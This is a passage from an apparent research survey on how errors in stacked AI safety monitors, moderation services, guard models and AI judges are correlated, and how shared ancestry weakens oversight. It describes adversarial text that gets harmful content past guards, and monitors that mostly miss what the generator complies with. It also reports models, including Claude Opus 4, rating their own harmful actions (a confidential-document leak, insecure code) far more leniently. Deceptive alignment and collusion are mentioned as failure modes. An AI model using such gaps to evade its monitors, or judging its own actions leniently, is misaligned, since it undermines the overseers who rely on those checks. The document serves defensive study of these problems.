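Correlated errors also make it harder to choose which cases to escalate. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) studied cascades in which language models answered questions and wrote code. He proved that a confidence score is most useful for escalation when it predicts the first model's errors but not the second's. A score that mostly reflects a question's difficulty will predict both models' errors, so using it will escalate many questions that the second model also gets wrong.

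Bouchard then simulated scores that all predicted the first model's mistakes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.9. When the scores reflected only that model's own mistakes, using them to choose what to escalate gave accuracy 3.2 to 5.7 percentage points higher than choosing at random across five benchmarks. When they reflected shared difficulty as strongly as the simulation allowed, the result ranged from a gain of 2.0 points to a loss of 1.8, with losses on three of the five benchmarks. The models were not safety monitors, but the argument applies to any pair of models that find the same cases hard. So a developer can't judge a cascade's first stage only by how well it predicts its own errors.

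The Gemini results show that a more expensive second model can be a worse choice. Flash had a lower error than Pro at every level of spending, even though Kramár and colleagues left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. The probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, Flash 20.7% and Pro 33.9%. Subtracting Flash's rate from the probe's shows that at least 21.8% of all the rewritten attacks got past the probe but not Flash, however much their misses overlapped. For Pro, the same subtraction gives a minimum of only 8.6%.

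## Content moderation services and guard models

Video platforms also have to choose which cases to escalate, and the largest ones take in hundreds of millions of new videos a day. People make these videos, so a probe has no generator activations to read, and the low-compute first stage needs another source of information. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) describes the cascade that TikTok uses.

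### TikTok's router and ranker

The first stage, called the router, keeps a bank of "seed" videos that represent known kinds of risky content. A clustering algorithm picks some of the seeds and annotators pick others. The router turns each new video into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar videos close together, and passes only videos near a seed to the second stage. TikTok can respond to a new kind of violation by adding seeds, without labelling data or retraining anything. But a violation unlike any seed never reaches the second stage.

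The second stage, the ranker, is a model that takes images and text as input and is built on a 7-billion-parameter language model from Mistral. The system gives it a yes-or-no question about the video and computes a score from the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no".

The router discards 97.5% of traffic, so it escalates 2.5%. Wang and colleagues put the cascade's compute at 1.5% of what the ranker would need to read everything. These figures don't quite fit together, because the formula for a cascade's compute gives at least 2.5% even if the router uses none, unless the escalated videos take less compute than average. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but by either figure the cascade cuts compute by a factor of at least 40.

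The ranker was also much more accurate than the conventional video classifier that TikTok compared it with. On 50,000 videos sampled from the router's output, the ranker's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 61.3%, compared with 36.8% for the classifier. In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on an average of 41% more videos, with increases ranging from 22% to 66%, and precision improved by 19%. Adding a stage to a cascade can't by itself catch more harm, so the increase presumably came from the ranker's greater accuracy.

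Neither test measured the router's misses, though the paper acknowledges that it can miss violations. The offline scores suggest how much this could matter. A model that flags every video has perfect recall, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of videos that break the rules. No model's best F1 can be lower than that, and the weakest model in the comparison scored 31.3%, so p is at most 18.6%. Violations that reach the ranker therefore make up less than 0.5% of all traffic. If one in 1,000 discarded videos broke the rules, the router would be missing at least 17% of all violations. TikTok could check by having people label a random sample of discarded videos, but at that rate they would have to watch about 1,000 to find each violation.

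### The price of human review

Human reviewers are often the last and most expensive stage. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, compared their cost with that of six AI models at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. Reviewing 1,500 videos cost $974 with professionals (about 65 cents each) and $28 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (about 2 cents each). The professionals had an F1 of 0.98 and the model 0.91. The F1 comparison somewhat favours the professionals because the reference labels were their own, with corrections from a senior colleague who checked a sample.

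Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 98% of the videos it should have flagged, about the same as the human reviewers' 97%, but its precision was 84%, compared with 98% for the reviewers. It would suit a first stage, with people reviewing only the videos it flags. Flash cost about 4 cents a video, so if it flagged 10% of ordinary traffic, the average cost including human review would be about 10 cents a video, a sixth of the cost of having people review everything.

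People and models also seem to make different mistakes. All six models wrongly classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. All six also failed to recognise a storyteller in an animal costume as children's content, while the reviewers got both videos right. In another case, a reviewer overlooked violent content about a fictional serial killer that every model caught. Levi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such differences occur.

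### Moderation services

A developer who doesn't want to train a monitor can call one over the internet. OpenAI offers a moderation endpoint, Microsoft offers Azure AI Content Safety, Amazon offers Comprehend and Bedrock Guardrails, and Google offers Model Armor and a moderation function in its Natural Language API. Jigsaw, a Google unit, developed Perspective, another widely used service. The developer sends a text, receives scores or verdicts for categories such as hate, and decides what to do with them.

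Moderation services score content on different scales. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), OpenAI returns any value from 0 to 1, Azure AI Content Safety a whole number from 0 to 7, and Model Armor one of four levels. Equal scores can also mean different things. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same 958,500 hateful sentences built from templates, and the average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation endpoint. Mistral's endpoint appeared to flag anything above about 0.63, and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40. A developer who combines services therefore has to calibrate each one separately.

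*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five moderation services in 2024, when prices were low. OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective were free. Azure Content Moderator, a separate product from Azure AI Content Safety, charged $0.40 per 1,000 calls. At the per-character rates in the audit, 1,000 messages of 500 characters would have cost $0.50 with Amazon Comprehend and $2.50 with Google. For a developer choosing a second layer, extra false alarms could easily matter more than these fees.

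The auditors sent the services more than five million queries. The table shows results for two of their four datasets. The first contains openly hateful online comments, and the second contains posts in which the prejudice is mostly implied.

| Service | Open hate missed | Harmless comments flagged | Implied hate missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
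| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 25.6% | 17.1% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

Google's service had low miss rates, but it flagged at least half of the harmless text. A veto stack that included it would raise all the same false alarms. Every service missed more implied hate than open hate. Hartmann and colleagues found that this is because the services rely heavily on words that name a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". They tend to flag neutral sentences that contain these words and miss hostile ones that don't. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. If several services use the same shortcut, they are likely to share both misses and false alarms.

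### Whether services miss the same content

The audit gives error rates for each service separately, and these only set limits on how often two services miss the same text. Their joint miss rate can't be higher than the lower of the two miss rates, or lower than the sum of the two minus 100%. On implied hate, OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective could therefore both have missed anywhere from 8.4% to 53.4% of the texts. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 29.4%.

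The limits are tighter when each service misses most cases. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guards on material based on more than 150 safety policies from eight fields, including finance and law. On its test of messaging platforms, Azure AI Content Safety caught 12.7% of violations and OpenAI's newer endpoint caught 14.7%. The share that both missed must be between 72.6% and 85.3%. That range is consistent with any φ from −0.16 to 0.92, so it barely constrains the correlation, but the developer's decision doesn't depend on the correlation because the pair catches at most 27.4% of violations.

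In finance, the joint miss rate for Azure's service and OpenAI's endpoint can be calculated from the published figures. Azure's recall rounded to zero, so together they missed the same 90.9% of violations that OpenAI's endpoint missed alone. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught 53.0% of the same violations. The finance test includes insider trading and money laundering, which a general moderation service may not be designed to detect. If two services don't cover a subject, both will miss violations in it, even if their models are very different.

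A German study, *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), directly measured how often two moderation services made the same errors. Annotators built its hate-speech dataset largely from examples that had fooled another classifier. OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective both got 315 of the examples wrong, reported as 42% of all the services' errors. The paper doesn't define that total exactly. If it is the number of test examples that at least one service got wrong, which fits the services' published scores, it comes to about 750 of 1,646. The services' average error rate would then be about 32%, and both would be wrong on 19% of examples, compared with the 10.5% expected if their errors were independent. That would put φ at about 0.4, close to the value for Yang's two AI judges, though here it covers false alarms as well as misses.

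Many of the shared errors were failures to detect hate speech that referred to a group indirectly or with altered spelling. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer of these cases, so the overlap there could be smaller, but an attacker would look for them.

Unusual dialects could have a similar effect. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 moderation systems on 1,341 texts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, and on translations of them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The systems performed significantly worse on this material. The results overstate the errors a Singaporean company would see, because the researchers generated about a fifth of the examples to make existing systems fail, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. But the texts and evaluation code are public, so a developer could run several services on them and count the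 shared misses before paying for a second one.

Different monitors are also likely to miss the same rare kinds of harm. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 language models to identify every violation in texts that often contained several. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 when each violation counted equally but only 0.54 when each category did, because it did much worse on uncommon categories such as drug abuse. The other models showed the same pattern. A text with two violations may still be blocked for the common one, so missing the rare one is most dangerous when it appears alone or the platform's rules permit the common one.

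### Guard models that developers can download

Several companies publish guard models whose weights anyone can download. A developer who runs one pays for the computing instead of per call. The table draws mostly on *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that lists the origins of the guards it tests. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Guard model | Developer | Base model | Sizes | Listed training data |
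|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1, 8 | HH-RLHF and in-house data |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 | 12 | In-house data |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | HH-RLHF and in-house data |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 0.6, 4, 8 | 1.19 million in-house examples |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss | 20, 120 | In-house data |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral 7B | 7 | 86,759 examples from WildGuardTrain |

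A guard model's size is only a rough guide to its cost. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, according to *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), so its arithmetic per token is close to that of a 4-billion-parameter guard. But it reasons before giving a verdict, and each extra token adds to the cost. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, so developers have to write their own. This lets them cover unusual subjects but makes them responsible for any gaps.

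Size is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the versions of Qwen3Guard with 4 and 8 billion parameters had the same average F1, 83.6%. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 80.9%, and the largest ShieldGemma scored 65.6%. The figures for Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma come from Qwen3Guard's developers. *Poly-Guard* independently found an average F1 of 0.485 for the smallest Llama Guard 3 and 0.423 for the version eight times its size. Both scores are low. A developer who pays for a larger guard may get no improvement in accuracy.

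Guards that do well on ordinary text may do poorly under attack. *Poly-Guard* took violations that five of the strongest guards had all caught and added adversarial text to them. On average, WildGuard then missed 19.8%, while MD-Judge 2, another open guard, missed 77.6% and IBM's Granite Guardian missed 92.8%. If all the guards were given the same altered texts, at least 70% got past both MD-Judge 2 and Granite Guardian. A stack that included WildGuard would have missed at most 19.8%, so including one robust guard mattered far more here than the number of guards.

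### Shared ancestry

Most of these guards are built from model families that their developers also sell or publish as generators. If a company runs a Llama model behind Llama Guard, or a Qwen model behind Qwen3Guard, its monitor and generator share an ancestor. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) notes that Llama Guard 4 derives from Llama 4 Scout, one of the generators it might be used to check. WildGuard shares an ancestor with the generator it checks only if that generator comes from Mistral.

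Guard models from different companies can share a base model or training data. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that Nvidia fine-tuned its two Aegis guards from Meta's Llama Guard. *TRACE* lists HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with human preference ratings, among the training data for both ShieldGemma and the first three generations of Llama Guard.

Such ties make it plausible that guards inherit the same blind spots, and there are some signs that they do. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral's moderation endpoint and its general-purpose model gave the two highest average hate scores in their tests, and they suggest this may be inherent to Mistral's architecture. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared four toxicity classifiers using Cohen's κ (kappa), a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when two classifiers always agree. Most pairs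 scored below 0.20, but Perspective and ToxiGen-RoBERTa reached 0.33 on one dataset. The paper gives shared training data or similar architectures as the likely reason.

But ancestry doesn't always predict agreement. When three guards judged the same answers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed most (κ = 0.66), although they have different developers and base models. ShieldGemma agreed less with each of them (0.47 and 0.48). The task also affects agreement. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard reached 0.84 in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), where they judged whether a model had refused a request, which is easier than judging whether an answer is harmful.

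κ also says little about shared misses, because it counts all the cases on which two guards agree, including the easy ones. Suppose 500 of 1,000 texts are harmful, and two guards each miss 50 of them and flag nothing harmless. If they never miss the same text, κ is 0.80. If they miss texts independently, it is 0.82. To find out whether a common ancestor causes shared misses, researchers need cases with known labels and guards that differ in ancestry but little else.

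A guard's training labels are harder to trace than its base model. *TRACE* lists only in-house data for Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, so it is unclear whether people or another model labelled the examples. If a model labelled them, as one did for Anthropic's probe, two guards trained on its labels could both learn its mistakes, even if their base models are unrelated.

Audits can have the same problem. Chua and colleagues took their reference labels from a majority vote of Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each of which agreed with human experts at a κ of about 0.70. If these models and two guards all label a harmful text harmless, the audit counts both guards as correct and does not record their shared miss.

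## Monitors that share a developer, base model or training data with what they check

A common origin can weaken a stack of monitors in two ways. Two guard models built on the same base may miss the same harmful cases, so the second adds little to the first. Sharing a developer, base model or training data with the generator may also cause a monitor to miss the cases where the generator goes wrong. Even a single monitor then protects less than one would expect from its miss rate, which is averaged over many cases the generator would have handled safely anyway.

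### Shared mistakes and harmful requests

The correlation between monitor and generator matters most when the generator is mistaken. Suppose a coding agent deletes files by running a command that its training data described incorrectly. A monitor fine-tuned from the same model has probably learned the same incorrect description, and so would pass the command. The monitor might miss 10% of bad actions overall but nearly all of those caused by errors it shares with the agent.

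When a generator complies with a harmful request, a monitor built on the same base model need not fail too. The generator may have complied because its refusal training failed, not because it had false information about the request. A monitor trained only to classify text as harmful or harmless could still catch the output.

They can go together, though, as Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three wordings of each with the same intent. In eight attempts at each request, Google's Gemma-4-31B complied at least once with 340 of the requests in one wording, 71 in another and 12 in the third. Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests, each set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. Four monitors read the request text, and three read Gemma's activations.

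The table covers the wording that Gemma answered most often. The last column is the correlation between Gemma answering a request and the monitor missing it, calculated from the published rates.

| Monitor | What it reads | Caught among 307 refused requests | Caught among 340 answered requests | φ with the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% | 0.30 |
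| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | Gemma's activations | 67% | 21% | 0.46 |
| Attention probe | Gemma's activations | 71% | 22% | 0.49 |
| Latent Guard | Gemma's activations | 66% | 24% | 0.42 |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, which are the ones a monitor needs to catch. The linear probe caught 43% of all the requests in this wording but only 21% of those that Gemma answered. An ordinary benchmark would have given the 43% figure.

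None of the four text guards derives from Gemma, so a shared base model can't explain this result for them. Karne's explanation is that Gemma and the monitors all treat the same feature of the wording as a sign of harm. To test this on Qwen3Guard, Karne left the text unchanged and shifted the guard's activations by their average difference between two of the wordings. The guard's flag rate on the answered requests rose from 26% to 100%. This is another example of the difficulty effect, with the generator's own refusals as one of the layers.

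The three monitors that read Gemma's activations have the highest correlations with Gemma, probably because they rely on some of the same internal signals as Gemma's refusals. Anthropic found that its probe and an external classifier complemented each other. This is compatible with Karne's result, because a probe can complement another monitor and still tend to fail when the generator does.

All seven monitors judged only the request. Both of Karne's graders found harmful answers to 86% of the requests that Gemma refused in one wording and answered in another. An exchange classifier, which also reads the answer, might well have caught more of these requests, but Karne did not test one.

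The overlap also depends on how the developer trains the monitor. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests. With the same base model, the guard's recall on new requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%. But the guard also flagged 9.4% of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, up from 0.4%.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

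Much larger studies have compared language models with each other, mostly on examinations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% at random.

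This matters for a judge that marks an answer by comparing it with its own. The share of a generator's wrong answers that such a judge accepts is

P(judge wrong | generator wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

Suppose the judge would also get half of the generator's missed questions wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of those shared errors, the judge accepts 30% of the generator's mistakes. If their wrong answers matched only at the chance rate of one in three, it would accept 17%.

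Kim and colleagues measured the second factor, which doesn't apply to monitors that output only "safe" or "unsafe", because two such monitors that are both wrong about a case must have given the same answer. The relevant measure for these monitors is how often they are wrong together, so the 60% can't be used as an estimate of φ.

Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace but only 2.2 on Helm. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than two average models, by 5 points on HuggingFace and 13.5 on Helm. In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

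So choosing a monitor from another company removes only part of the overlap in errors, and choosing a more accurate one may add some back. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may agree more often when wrong simply because they choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth. Company names can also fail to show how similar two models are. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

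Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure compares their agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

κp = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. Goel and colleagues compute it by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, assumes that each model gives the right answer the average probability it gives right answers across all questions, and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option.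 Independent models with that accuracy would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 65.3%, of the questions. If the two models actually agree on 80%, κp is 0.147/0.347, or 0.42.

For two monitors that give yes-or-no verdicts and have equal error rates, κp equals φ. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful cases, and 4.6% of cases are missed by both. The monitors then give the same verdict on 89.2% of harmful cases, compared with the 82% expected if their errors were independent, so κp is 0.072/0.18, or 0.4.

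Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The score a judge gave a model correlated with how similar the two were, at 0.84 on average. Some of this reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B correct on 67%. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

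Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who favour candidates like themselves, but it can arise without favouritism. A judge without an answer key will accept wrong answers that match its own and reject right ones that don't, so models that share its errors will score well. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to mark the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones. Hiding which model wrote an answer would reduce favouritism but would not correct for shared errors. That requires an answer key, a test or another outside source of information.

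Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two sets of exam questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. They make no causal claim, because nobody can make a model less similar to others without also changing how capable it is.

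### Effective votes

Error correlation also limits what a developer gains by asking many models and taking the majority verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this limit with a formula from survey sampling. If k judges each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ̄, then the variance of the panel's average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ̄)/k. A panel of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

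n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

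The majority verdict of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the panel would have reached about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Shared families explained little of the correlation between judges. Judges from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from two families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family raised the mean correlation to about 0.44.

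Kohli also reports that shared difficulty explains just 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%, with an item's difficulty measured by how much the human annotators disagreed about it. This does not contradict Eckhardt and Lee, whose theory concerns the items that models get wrong, which need not be the ones people disagree about. The 6.8% shows only that human disagreement is a poor predictor of the models' errors.

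In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the same formula to newer models, including a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The table compares their results with Kohli's and with those of *Hidden Clones* (2026), which used a different formula for its effective number.

| Panel | Task | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models, Kohli | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.18 |
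| The same 9 models | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.44 | 1.99 |
| 10 open-weight judges, Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| 3 frontier models, Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| The same 3 frontier models | Choosing the better answer in a safety dataset | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| 17 vision-language models, *Hidden Clones* | Answering questions | 0.67 within families, 0.53 across | 2.86 |

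The ten open-weight judges were five models, each prompted in two ways. They were less accurate than the frontier models on the general task (63% against 92%), and their errors were more independent. Errors were about as correlated among frontier models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

Pairs of one frontier model and one open-weight model had a correlation (φ) of only 0.07 on that task. Their error rates were so different that φ could not have exceeded about 0.49, but the overlap was small even allowing for that. Adding five weak judges to six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83, but the majority verdict of the eleven was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%). In a veto stack, the weak judges' false alarms would be the bigger problem.

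The number of effective votes describes a panel whose verdicts the developer averages, but it doesn't give the miss rate of a veto stack. Take nine judges that each miss 10% of harmful cases, with a correlation of 0.391 between every pair. If 22% of the cases are hard, and each judge independently misses 45% of those and none of the others, all nine miss about 0.02% of cases. If instead all nine judges miss the same 4.2% of cases and each independently misses about 6% of the rest, the stack misses 4.2%. The panel has 2.18 effective votes in both scenarios, although the stack misses more than 200 times as many harmful cases in the second. A developer who wants to know how a large stack will perform has to count the cases that every layer missed.

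Hossain and colleagues showed experimentally that an average correlation can mislead in another way. They reversed the correct labels on cases where a group of judges with the same weakness already supported the wrong answer. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared more independent even as its majority verdicts got worse.

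Nearly all these figures come from examinations and grading. Only one row of the table concerns safety, and the judges there chose between two answers and did not decide whether to block one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which also concerns grading, reports correlated errors between two kinds of judge and only small gains from combining them in a cascade. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. That figure overstates how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three.

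There is much less evidence about harm itself. Of the 21 pairs of monitors in Karne's study, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent. In the German hate-speech data, the φ between two moderation services appeared to be about 0.4, close to Kohli's figure, but those examples were unusually hard. Examination errors often come from gaps in factual knowledge, whereas a monitor may miss harm because of its written policy or its threshold, both of which a developer can change. Monitors' misses are probably positively correlated, but there is little reason to expect the same correlations as on examinations.

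### Models that check their own work

The closest possible relationship is for a model to monitor itself, as coding agents already do when they review their own changes to a program. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models rate an action more leniently when it appears to be their own.

The experiment kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, the model saw the action in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. In the other conditions, the model had to rate the action in the same reply that produced it or in its next reply.

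In one experiment, the model wrote fixes for real software problems, and each project's own tests showed which fixes worked. When the model rated its own code in a new conversation, it rated a working fix above a failed one 99% of the time (an AUROC of 0.99). This fell to 92% when it gave the rating in its next reply and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same reply as the code. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for failed fixes, which a monitor is meant to catch.

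In another test, the model had written insecure code after reading misleading comments in the project's files. In one setting, it was five times as likely to approve such code under the self-monitoring format. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Large shifts towards greater caution also happened, but a fifth to a tenth as often.

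Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference. Ratings in a new conversation usually stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. Letting the model reason more didn't consistently help either.

The effect was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. When Khullar and colleagues placed another model's code in the conversation as if the monitor had written it, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Developers usually test monitors on a fixed collection of other models' outputs. Such a test would have given the self-monitoring format an AUROC of 0.99, but on the model's own code it was 0.89 or 0.92. A developer who set the threshold from that test would miss more bad code than expected.

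A new conversation largely avoids the problem, even if the same model does the rating. In this experiment, at least, sharing a conversation with the generator impaired the monitor more than sharing all of its weights. But a separate monitor takes more computation, because it has to process the whole record again, while a rating within the conversation can reuse the generator's computation.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) also found little sign that models are worse at checking their own answers. GPT, Grok and Gemini models judged whether answers had adopted an error that the researchers planted. Their average F1 was 84.4% on their own answers and 83.4% on other models' answers. The planted errors did not come from the generators' training, which may be why sharing a model with the generator mattered so little.

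Khullar and colleagues' tests are closer to a safety monitor's work than the examination studies are, since they include insecure code and leaked documents. But the scenarios were short, the prompts were simple, and only the code-correctness test had objective labels. In the other tests, the researchers could show that ratings changed but not how many more harmful actions a monitor would miss.

### Safety training as another layer

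The generator's own safety training is also a layer, and developers usually combine several training methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether such methods would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those people with a model.
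- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on a weaker supervisor's labels.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering alters the activations associated with concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models, and the developer trains a stronger model on the results.

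Dung and Mai then considered seven conditions that might defeat these techniques. Developers might be unwilling to accept a technique's cost, or AI capabilities might become extreme or jump suddenly. Models might start pretending to share human goals early in training, or might collude with each other. Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model misbehave broadly. Checking an answer might be hardly easier than producing it. Finally, a model might apply its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

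For each combination, they judged whether the technique is vulnerable. Their summary table sometimes differs from their written analysis, as the counts below show.

| Technique | Vulnerable, by the summary table | Vulnerable, by the written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 5 of 7 | 5 |
| RLAIF | 6 | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 6 | 6 |
| Debate | 5, with 1 unclear | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | 2 | 2 |
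| Scientist AI | 1, with 2 unclear | 2, with 1 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | 2 | 4 |

They call iterated amplification and Scientist AI the most promising strategies on paper because these have the fewest failure modes. But their written analysis says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, while their table marks it as safe from both. If the written analysis is right, representation engineering has fewer weaknesses than iterated amplification and also costs much less.

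Dung and Mai's main finding is that RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, the three techniques that fit most easily into current training, share five of the seven weaknesses they consider. They recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering because, according to their table, the two share only one weakness, dangerous generalization. Elsewhere they write that representation engineering is vulnerable only to early deception, which would mean the two share no weaknesses, but that contradicts both the table and their own discussion of the technique.

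Techniques can also share a weakness without their failures being strongly correlated. Dung and Mai count a condition as a failure mode if it creates a "non-negligible" chance of failure, and they give no probabilities. Suppose a condition that threatens two techniques occurs 10% of the time, and that each technique otherwise fails 1% of the time. φ is about 0.39 if each independently fails half the time when the condition occurs, but about 0.04 if each fails only a tenth of the time. Both cases would get the same mark in the table, although failures in the second are nearly independent.

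Another problem with Dung and Mai's argument for combining techniques is that its arithmetic doesn't fit methods that train the same model. They calculate that ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failure, would all fail only once in ten billion times if they were independent. This calculation suits a veto stack, where any one layer can block an output. But training methods such as RLHF and RLAIF adjust the same set of weights, which produces one generator with one tendency to comply or refuse. If the second method weakens the effect of the first, the first can't block the output separately. An external monitor can, but Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of their comparison. Some of their conditions would also make a monitor less effective. For instance, if checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it, a monitor no more capable than the generator is likely to pass many of the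 generator's mistakes.

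## Written rules and AI judges checking agent actions

Written rules have no base model and no training data, so they can't inherit a blind spot from the generator or from another monitor. They might still fail on the same cases as a language model if those cases are hard for any monitor. Yang tested this on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as shell commands, database queries and changes to cloud accounts.

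### The actions and the five layers

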